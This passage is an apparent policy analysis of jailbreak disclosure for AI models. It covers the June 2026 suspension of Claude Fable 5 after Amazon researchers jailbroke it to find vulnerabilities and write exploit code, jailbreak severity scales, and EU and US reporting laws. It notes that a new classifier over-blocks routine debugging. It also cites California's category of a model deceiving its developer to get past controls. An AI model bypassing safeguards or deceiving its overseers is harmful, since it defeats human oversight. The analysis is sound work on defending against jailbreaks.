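4. **Reward, credit and publish.** Developers would pay for the bounties. After the embargo, finders could publish under their own names, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

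The researcher with five affected models would benefit mainly because the first company she tells would no longer decide whether the others hear about the flaw. All five companies would get the same notice on the same day, unlike those in CERT/CC's 2025 case. The specialists would also help, because a model can produce confident instructions for a weapon that wouldn't work, and a general software coordinator may not be able to tell that the instructions are wrong.

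The proposal has a gap, because the clearinghouse can't notify "all affected" developers until someone has tried the jailbreak on their models. The clearinghouse should probably run these tests itself, with the developers' written permission, since it could then test every participating model the same way and repeat the test after each fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would confirm that a fix works. If developers reported their own fix dates, the figures on how long fixes took would depend on unverified claims from the companies being measured.

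#### A store of dangerous techniques

A clearinghouse with hundreds of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger of collecting flaws centrally, and FLARE-AI by default keeps no copies of the reports it sends. But every recipient still has a copy, so if a report goes to twenty organisations, carelessness at any one of them could leak it.

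An old jailbreak can still be dangerous after a fix, because it may work on a later model or on downloaded copies that nobody has updated. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by giving full details only to developers whose models fail the test, and by deleting them once they are no longer useful for testing or training. It could keep the date, severity and affected models for its statistics. Some risk would remain, but the Forum's members already exchange collections of jailbreaks, so such collections would exist even without the clearinghouse.

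#### Competition law

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to delay products or raise prices. The Forum spent about a year on the scope and legal protections of its agreement, which limits what members share and how they may use it. The Forum says these limits keep the sharing within competition law. This suggests the problem is manageable for a narrow exchange of technical information. A clearinghouse might have less difficulty, since it could write to each company separately and let each decide on its own fix. It would need to be more careful if it asked all the developers to withdraw a feature together.

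#### Liability

A report also creates evidence that the developer knew about the jailbreak, which victims' lawyers can use if someone later causes harm with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from recording risks, and they suggest that it may explain some of the silence. As support, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from AI. OpenAI later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI worried about lawsuits, but not that it or anyone else ignored a jailbreak report because of them.

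The Forum similarly argues that companies will share less if sharing can lead to penalties or trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Some protection for sharing makes sense, since a company shouldn't be worse off for having warned its rivals. But that protection shouldn't extend to a company that received a warning and did nothing. An independent, dated record would help by making it riskier to ignore a report than to answer it.

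#### Reports that nobody has to act on

A developer can refuse to join the clearinghouse, or join and leave a jailbreak unfixed. Software coordinators can threaten to publish a flaw's details if a company is slow to fix it, but a clearinghouse can hardly publish a working jailbreak that gets a model to help with a weapon. It could instead publish that a named model has had an unresolved serious jailbreak for 60 days. This might embarrass a company that sells its models as secure. It would probably have less effect on a company that doesn't accept jailbreak reports, which could even look good because it would have no recorded jailbreaks. The clearinghouse would therefore also have to list the developers that refuse its reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that its data could support compulsory deadlines for fixes, which only a government could impose.

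### Which of these routes include deployers?

CERT/CC's notice is the only one of these that deployers can simply read, but the 2025 notice would have been little use to them. It names consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude but no model versions, so a business that had built a product on one of the underlying models couldn't tell whether the notice applied.

The Forum's nine permitted uses don't include warning customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are parties to the agreement and also host Claude on their cloud services. A host that learned of a jailbreak through the agreement might be able to filter it for its customers, but the permitted use for finding and repairing vulnerabilities covers only a member's own systems. FLARE-AI sends reports to developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through retrained models, like the bank's,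 for future work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want users to hear about jailbreaks when it is safe, but their clearinghouse would notify only developers and governments during the embargo. This matters little to deployers like the insurer, because the developer's own filter protects them. But the bank and the clinic would learn of the jailbreak only when the embargo ends, on the same day as potential attackers.

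## Who decides that a jailbreak is an emergency?

Even if every affected developer learned of a jailbreak on the same day, they could disagree about whether to fix it that night or next month. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how urgent a report from Amazon researchers was. The government considered the finding a threat to national security and issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all customers. Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Most of these details, including its understanding of the government's concern, come from Anthropic, which had a reason to present the order as a mistake.

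### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic protected it with its strongest safety classifiers. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak.

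Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. As a host of Claude and a participant in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot, Amazon had a private channel to Anthropic that most researchers don't have. Anthropic writes only that the government "became aware" of the report. It doesn't say who passed it on or whether Amazon had told Anthropic first. If the government heard first, Anthropic had no chance to block the technique before officials considered an order.

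The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an export control directive, which governments normally use to restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

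Customers therefore learned of the suspension only as it happened, on a Friday evening, and Anthropic couldn't tell them how long it would last. Neither of its two accounts mentions any earlier warning to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud services also offered Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so deployers had something to switch to. The timing also limited the damage, because a business that had adopted Fable 5 on its first day had used it for only three days and may still have had its previous model set up. A year later, the same order would have disrupted products built and tested around Fable 5.

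*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against leading AI models. The firm advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could have kept its American users online, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people to prepare for an order that might never come.

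### Was the finding serious?

Anthropic's main argument is that Fable 5 gave the Amazon researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. On the day of the order, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models, and all eight could also write the exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, taking Fable 5 offline did almost nothing to stop an attacker who wanted the same results.

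This argument has two weaknesses. The first is that, by Anthropic's own categories, the safeguards had let through exploit code they were supposed to catch, even if it was easy to get elsewhere. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities. Its account of 30 June included the exploit code but still called what the technique had unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work". About two days later, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop. It put exploit development under "high-risk dual use", meaning work that security professionals do every day but that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and said that it expected to block such work for now.

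The second weakness is that the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. The technique may be able to produce more, since a handful of examples doesn't establish its limit. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual, but no outside tester has published a result confirming this.

The government's case is harder to set out because, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The best case for the order probably starts from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. If one team got past them within three days of release, an official could reasonably worry about what a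 foreign intelligence service might do with the same technique and more time, even though the first few results were dull.

The order's terms fit that worry, since they excluded only foreigners, but they would have been a poor defence against the jailbreak itself. American criminals could use it too, and a foreign spy could use an American's account. Barring Anthropic's foreign employees also risked keeping some of the people who understood the safeguards away from the model they had to repair.

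Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This overstates the case a little, because the government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic had blocked one technique and didn't require the model to be impossible to jailbreak. But Anthropic is right that the standard would apply to nearly every developer. If a single narrow jailbreak justifies a suspension, the case for suspending Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was much stronger, because FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on each. The government could answer that a jailbreak of a more capable model is more dangerous, which is true, but it would then have to show that the Fable 5 jailbreak gave users access to the extra capability.

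The order Anthropic received was less specific than the A320 directive, which named the faulty computer version and the repair. Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted the order, and wrote that evening that it had reviewed one "that we believe is the basis" for it. A developer that has to guess which flaw a government means could easily repair the wrong one.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law and based on technical facts, and neither side claimed that developers should have the final say. The dispute was about how much evidence the government needed and whether it had to explain itself. A suspension of a day or two, while government testers compared Fable 5 with other models, would have been easy to defend. Anthropic had made a first comparison with GPT-5.5 by the evening of the order, so such tests don't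 take weeks. The controls lasted eighteen days, which is much harder to justify on the published evidence.

### What the fix did

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return for a set of American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone. This order makes sense if officials cared mostly about who could use each model. Anthropic knew the Glasswing organisations by name, but it knew little about most of Fable 5's users.

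For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise and block what the Amazon report had described. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic announced this the same day and restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, so customers there had about a day's notice. Those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were told only that access would come back "as quickly as possible". A deployer that relies on a cloud host, such as the bank, couldn't tell from this when to switch back.

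Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Kumari reports that in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The two results aren't comparable, because it is easier to train a classifier to block one known technique than to block many.

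Even a 1% failure rate can be significant when attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. After 100 attempts the chance would be about 63%. This isn't alarming, because the answers are vague and dozens of blocked requests from one account are easy to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate such patterns.

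When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and write the same exploit demonstration. A person who repeats the Amazon researchers' request may therefore get the answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stop it. If Anthropic is right that the finding was minor, this is harmless, but then the classifier did very little for security. The classifier is a useful repair only if the technique could have drawn something more dangerous out of Fable 5, a possibility Anthropic rejects.

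The new classifier led to more refusals for users. Fable 5's classifiers already had a wide "safety margin", meaning Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. The new classifier flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to block. Anthropic hasn't published how many more of these requests the new classifier stops, so a software company can't tell from the announcement how much of its work will now go to the weaker model.

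The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but gives no numbers. If government testers thought so highly of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to stay under export controls for eighteen days. Perhaps the officials who issued the order hadn't asked CAISI, or had asked and weren't persuaded, or CAISI's view was more qualified than Anthropic's summary suggests.

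### Two scales for grading jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a kind of security problem can never be fully solved, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide which cases to deal with first. Software already has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

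Anthropic published a draft in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes it as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risk when someone bypasses a model's restrictions. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four factors and adds up the results:

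- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
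- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

If capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score gives a provisional level, which the grader may raise but never lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that increases the danger.

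Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 in software that a huge number of programs use. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. Breadth might have been low if the technique found only that one flaw, but a grader could still have raised the level, because a new critical flaw in such widely used software is one of the reasons the draft gives for doing so. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

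The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework followed in November, with four very similar factors. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes the resemblance and that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped to write it. The Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3:

| Factor | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
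|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | Cyberattack abilities close to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesigning the technique |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
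| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look the technique up |

The first two factors measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most. Tom's Hardware reports that it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The ceiling prevents a jailbreak that offers nothing new from getting a high rating because it is easy to find. The floor presumably prevents a very dangerous jailbreak from getting a low rating because few people could discover it. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary measures, such as a platform's usage policies and standard security ratings, should deal with it.

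Both scales cover only cyberattacks. They would have been no use for the chemical-weapon jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI.

### Scoring the Fable 5 report

By Anthropic's account, eight other models did the same thing as the model in the Amazon finding, so the capability gain is zero and the finding scores CJS-0 regardless of the other factors. The Forum's framework gives the same result.

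To support the order, the government would have to show that the gain was above zero, perhaps because the technique could have produced results that no other available model could match. The other factors would then count, and on some of them the finding looks worse than "minor," the word Anthropic used. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, so breadth was above zero. Weaponization might score fairly high, because the technique, as Anthropic describes it, doesn't seem to require much skill.

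Anthropic's draft scores a technique 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, as Amazon apparently did, and gives the maximum score if the technique is so easy to find that it might as well be public. The Amazon technique could plausibly meet both descriptions, so one honest grader could give it 0 and another the maximum.

But this would matter only after they had agreed on capability gain, which the scales don't settle. Anthropic tested what the report contained, while an official worried about foreign spies would want to know the most that the technique could achieve. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state which of the two it measures and how long the testers tried. If both sides had used either scale in June, they would still have disagreed, but they would have known it was about one number, which a few days of testing could have narrowed down.

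### A flaw in every model can score zero

Measuring capability gain makes sense when a jailbreak affects one model, but it can badly understate the danger when the same jailbreak affects many. Suppose a technique gets five companies' models to help with a kind of cyberattack that no tool could assist with the day before. The first company compares its jailbroken model with what else is available, sees that the other four models now give the same help, and scores the gain as zero. If the other four companies do the same, all five will report the jailbreak as merely informational, even though attackers have gained a great deal.

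To avoid this, the comparison should exclude any model that needs the same jailbreak. Anthropic's argument about Fable 5 meets this rule, since Anthropic said the other models needed no jailbreak. Both scales should state the rule explicitly, because a developer under pressure has a strong incentive to choose the comparison that makes its model look best.

A harder problem is that the baseline moves as models improve, so a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain in 2026 may score 0 in 2028. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that knocks a website offline. An attacker can already buy this on the black market or get it from a model with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak that helps with it adds little. Scoring jailbreaks against what attackers can already get is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but one company can then lower the scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's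 models by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards. If that model's weights are public, nobody can take it back and the scores stay down.

Deployers need a different measure from the developer's score. According to Kumari, Microsoft says that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A jailbreak that scores zero because it teaches attackers nothing new could still be an emergency for a clinic if it lets a stranger use the clinic's assistant to read patient records. The existence of equally capable models doesn't make this less serious, because only the clinic's assistant has access to the records. The developer's score can't reflect that access, since the developer doesn't know what each deployer has connected to the model.

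### Should a developer grade its own model?

There are good practical reasons to let the developer give the first score. It can search its records to see whether anyone has used the jailbreak, measure how often the jailbreak works, and test the model with the safeguards switched off to find out what they were blocking. An outside body would need days to arrange that access, and such a delay is harmful in an emergency.

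The most important factor is also the one over which the developer has the most discretion. The developer decides which rival models to test, how hard to push its own, and which of the reported results to compare. Anthropic's tests may well have been fair, and because it named the models it used, others who have the report can repeat them. But it ran the tests while an order was keeping its newest product off the market, and a company in that position could easily stop looking once it had a reassuring answer.

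The Fable 5 case is also a warning against leaving the decision to a government alone. Officials have no product to protect, but they can be too cautious, partly because they get blamed for attacks and rarely for outages. Anthropic at least published claims that others can test, whereas if officials keep their reasons secret, nobody can tell whether they considered the comparison with other models at all.

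The A320 arrangement, in which Airbus proposed how urgent the problem was and the regulators decided, seems better than either. For a jailbreak, the developer could send a provisional score within hours, along with the technique and the comparison behind the score. A body such as CAISI, which already tests these models, could then repeat the test for capability gain and publish the score with a short explanation that leaves out the technique. Meanwhile, the developer could take precautions without admitting that the flaw was serious.

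This wouldn't remove every disagreement. CAISI is part of the government, and its testers might come under pressure from officials who have already made up their minds. A third opinion from the UK's institute, or from one of the private groups that tested Fable 5 before launch, would help when the first two scores are far apart.

Under Anthropic's rule, a grader can raise a score but not lower it, which offers some protection against a developer that wants to play a flaw down. The rule doesn't help if the developer sets the capability gain to zero at the start, because the scoring then stops. It would be safer to require a second grader whenever a developer gives a zero to a finding that an outsider has reported as serious.

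### What does a high score require anyone to do?

So far, neither jailbreak scale comes with deadlines like those CISA sets for federal agencies. The Forum advises against relying on its framework before the comment period ends on 21 December.

Anthropic has made one promise that depends on severity, which is to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the worst class of jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating harm to power grids or banks. That is a very high bar, because the harm has already begun, but it is only an example, and Anthropic may well act sooner, as it did over the much milder Amazon finding. The promise has the same loophole as aviation's reporting deadlines, because nothing limits how long the company may take to confirm the problem.

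Two other commitments don't depend on a score. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours, so someone with an urgent report at the weekend might not have to wait until Monday for a reply. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the "appropriate government counterparts" and share its new safeguards with them for independent testing. As part of this, it will join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government is setting up under an executive order of June 2026.

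These promises would have been useful on 12 June. If Anthropic had known of the Amazon report and sent it to the government with its own comparison of other models, officials would have had both before they decided anything. But Anthropic alone decides which jailbreaks are "significant" and what counts as "quickly", and it can drop the promises at any time.

None of them mentions customers. Anthropic will tell a user when a classifier has blocked a request, but it hasn't promised to tell deployers or hosts when somebody finds a jailbreak, however severe. A bank that runs Claude through a cloud company could therefore hear about a CJS-4 jailbreak after several government departments do, or not at all.

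The scales don't bind governments either. They don't specify at what level officials should order a suspension, what evidence they should show the developer, or when they should let the model return. Anthropic wants the rules for such decisions "codified in strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers.

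## What do AI laws require, and within what time?

The European Union and several American states already regulate AI developers, but their laws mostly require developers to report harm to an authority after it happens. The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to warn deployers, but lawmakers have postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Who has duties under the AI Act?

Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under their own name. If a software company builds a product on another developer's model, the company is the provider of the product and the developer is the provider of the model. A business that builds an assistant for its own use can also be a provider.

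The Act's strictest rules for AI systems cover only those it calls high-risk. Some are safety parts of products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others have sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets a loan or sorting emergency patients by urgency (Annex III). Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The email assistants at the insurer, the travel agency, the bank and the clinic are probably not high-risk, because answering customers' email isn't among the listed uses. Even so, a flaw that makes one of them send private records to a stranger can do a lot of harm.

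The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A developer has extra duties if its model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations.

### The duty to correct a system and inform its deployers

Suppose a software company uses another company's model to build a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and sells it to hospitals. A researcher discovers that a maliciously crafted document can change a patient's place in the queue.

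The European Commission's *Article 20* page reproduces the Act's rule for this case. If the software company has reason to think its system doesn't meet the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the hospitals. If the flaw endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must investigate at once and inform the authorities.

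The hostile document would probably trigger this duty, because high-risk systems must withstand attacks by outsiders. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, which makes Article 20 much more useful for security flaws than a duty to report incidents.

Article 20 has two weaknesses. First, it requires correction and investigation "immediately" but sets no time limit for informing deployers. The Cyber Resilience Act has the same gap. Second, it binds the software company but not the developer of the model inside the system. If the flaw is in the model, the developer will probably hear of it first, and the software company can't warn hospitals until it knows about the flaw too.

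Article 25 of the Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give. The software company could use that agreement to require the supplier to report serious flaws within a day.

Article 25 also covers a business that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The business becomes the provider, and the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many developers will probably put that statement in their standard terms.

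### The deployer's duty to stop

Deployers of high-risk systems have to monitor them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must suspend such a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the provider or distributor, and the authority, "without undue delay". The duty to suspend is stricter than CISA's three-day deadline, which lets American agencies keep using a server while they fix it.

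Suspending a system can be dangerous. A hospital that switches off its sorting system on a busy night needs staff who can do the work without it. The article makes no exception for cases where stopping is riskier than carrying on. This danger is another reason to arrange a fallback in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues advised.

The wording of the duty to suspend fits injections better than jailbreaks. Hospital staff are using the system exactly as instructed when a hostile document misleads it. If someone jailbreaks the system, the hospital could argue that this person wasn't following the instructions, so the duty doesn't apply.

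If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the distributor or importer and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. The law firm Freshfields writes that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. An automated reply shouldn't count as an answer.

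### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident as one in which a system "directly or indirectly" led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

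The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, on an unofficial website that reproduces the Act, gives the latest permitted dates:

- **two days** after becoming aware of a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **ten days** after becoming aware of an incident in which someone died;
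- **15 days** after becoming aware of any other serious incident.

The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a hospital that waits a week to call the software company may use up much of the company's time to report. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell other deployers of the same system.

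It also requires the provider to inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to experiment with fixes should therefore send a short first report before it starts, and keep an exact copy of the unaltered system.

When one company has developed both the model and the high-risk system, it usually reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This change from the Omnibus makes sense because such a company may have customers in all 27 member states. But a national authority worried about one of these systems has to ask the AI Office to act, and the office can take four months to say whether it will, though it can also act sooner on its own initiative. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the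 AI Office may delay action against AI agents, and the four-month limit supports their warning.

### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The duties on high-risk systems should have begun to apply on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, the European Parliament and Council moved them to two later dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems with the sensitive uses in Annex III;
- **2 August 2028** for systems in the regulated products in Annex I.

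Articles 20, 25 and 26 don't apply until these dates. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report before then.

Lawmakers gave two reasons for the delay: the technical standards weren't ready, and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. These are good reasons to postpone detailed testing but weaker reasons to postpone a warning, since a company doesn't need a technical standard to tell a hospital about a flaw it has already confirmed. However, Article 20 depends on whether a system meets the Act's other requirements, so lawmakers couldn't have left it in force while delaying those requirements. They would have had to write a separate duty to warn.

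Even after 2027, some systems will stay exempt. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. This may discourage repairs. If replacing a flawed AI model counts as a significant change, the provider has a reason to keep it and add a filter instead. The Commission could remove this incentive by stating that security repairs don't end the exemption.

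### The rule on jailbreaks that already applies

One new EU rule deals with jailbreaks, but only for sexual material. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The rule applies from 2 December 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

A system made for another purpose also breaks the ban if two conditions are met. People must be able to get such material from it predictably and without significant technical changes. The provider must also lack reasonable safeguards to prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse". According to the law's introduction, misuse includes getting around the safeguards, as in a jailbreak. After a report, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, given how it was released. A developer that published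 its model's weights would therefore have to act on a report, but would not have to repair every copy, which would be impossible.

If a provider ignores reports of such a jailbreak, its product could be illegal to sell in the EU. No similar rule covers jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons, but lawmakers could extend the same wording to them without creating a new kind of duty.

But the ban doesn't set a number of days for the correction or require the provider to tell deployers. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce the banned material. A travel agency whose assistant has poor safeguards can lawfully keep using it to answer email.

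### Duties of the companies that develop models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows. The Omnibus left them in force.

Article 53 requires developers to give documentation to businesses that build systems on their models, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must help those businesses understand what the model can and can't do. A confirmed jailbreak is arguably a limitation they need to know about, but the Act's list of required contents includes matters such as the model's architecture, licence and formats, not newly discovered flaws. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk.

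Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models against attacks, reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it promise to send a first report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

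- **two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- **ten days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day category comes closest to covering a security flaw, but it applies to breaches that have already occurred.

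Two other promises in the Code are more useful before anyone is harmed. Signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update the report if something seriously undermines that explanation. They also promise to answer questions from businesses that build on their models, normally within 14 days.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. Meta must still obey Article 55, which sets no fixed deadlines. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act itself contains relatively little on the misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. The most detailed European rules on jailbreaks are therefore in a voluntary code.

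#### Can the Commission withdraw a model?

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also request mitigations if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A developer that doesn't comply with a request can be fined.

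Anthropic asked for something like this after the American order in June. A developer facing the Commission would at least know which law applied, and might get a chance to present its tests before losing its customers. But the process could be too slow for an emergency, and a recall has little effect on a model that people have downloaded. Article 93 also doesn't require the Commission to notify deployers before a model becomes unavailable.

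### State laws in the United States

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have both passed laws regulating frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

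SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

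A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth doesn't, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, not a person getting around the safeguards. So a developer that confirms a very dangerous jailbreak doesn't have to report it to California unless someone has already used it to cause a disaster.

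New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also counted a critical failure of a model's technical controls as a safety incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak might well have met that test. The final Act follows California's approach much more closely, so a jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone probably doesn't trigger the 72-hour deadline.

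Illinois has a measure of its own, SB 315. Developers shouldn't assume that its deadlines match either of the others, since New York kept a different deadline even while following California on much else. (Congress has also discussed a bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.)

The incident reports required by California and New York don't go to deployers, so a bank that uses an affected model would depend on the state or the developer to warn it voluntarily.

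### The executive order of June 2026

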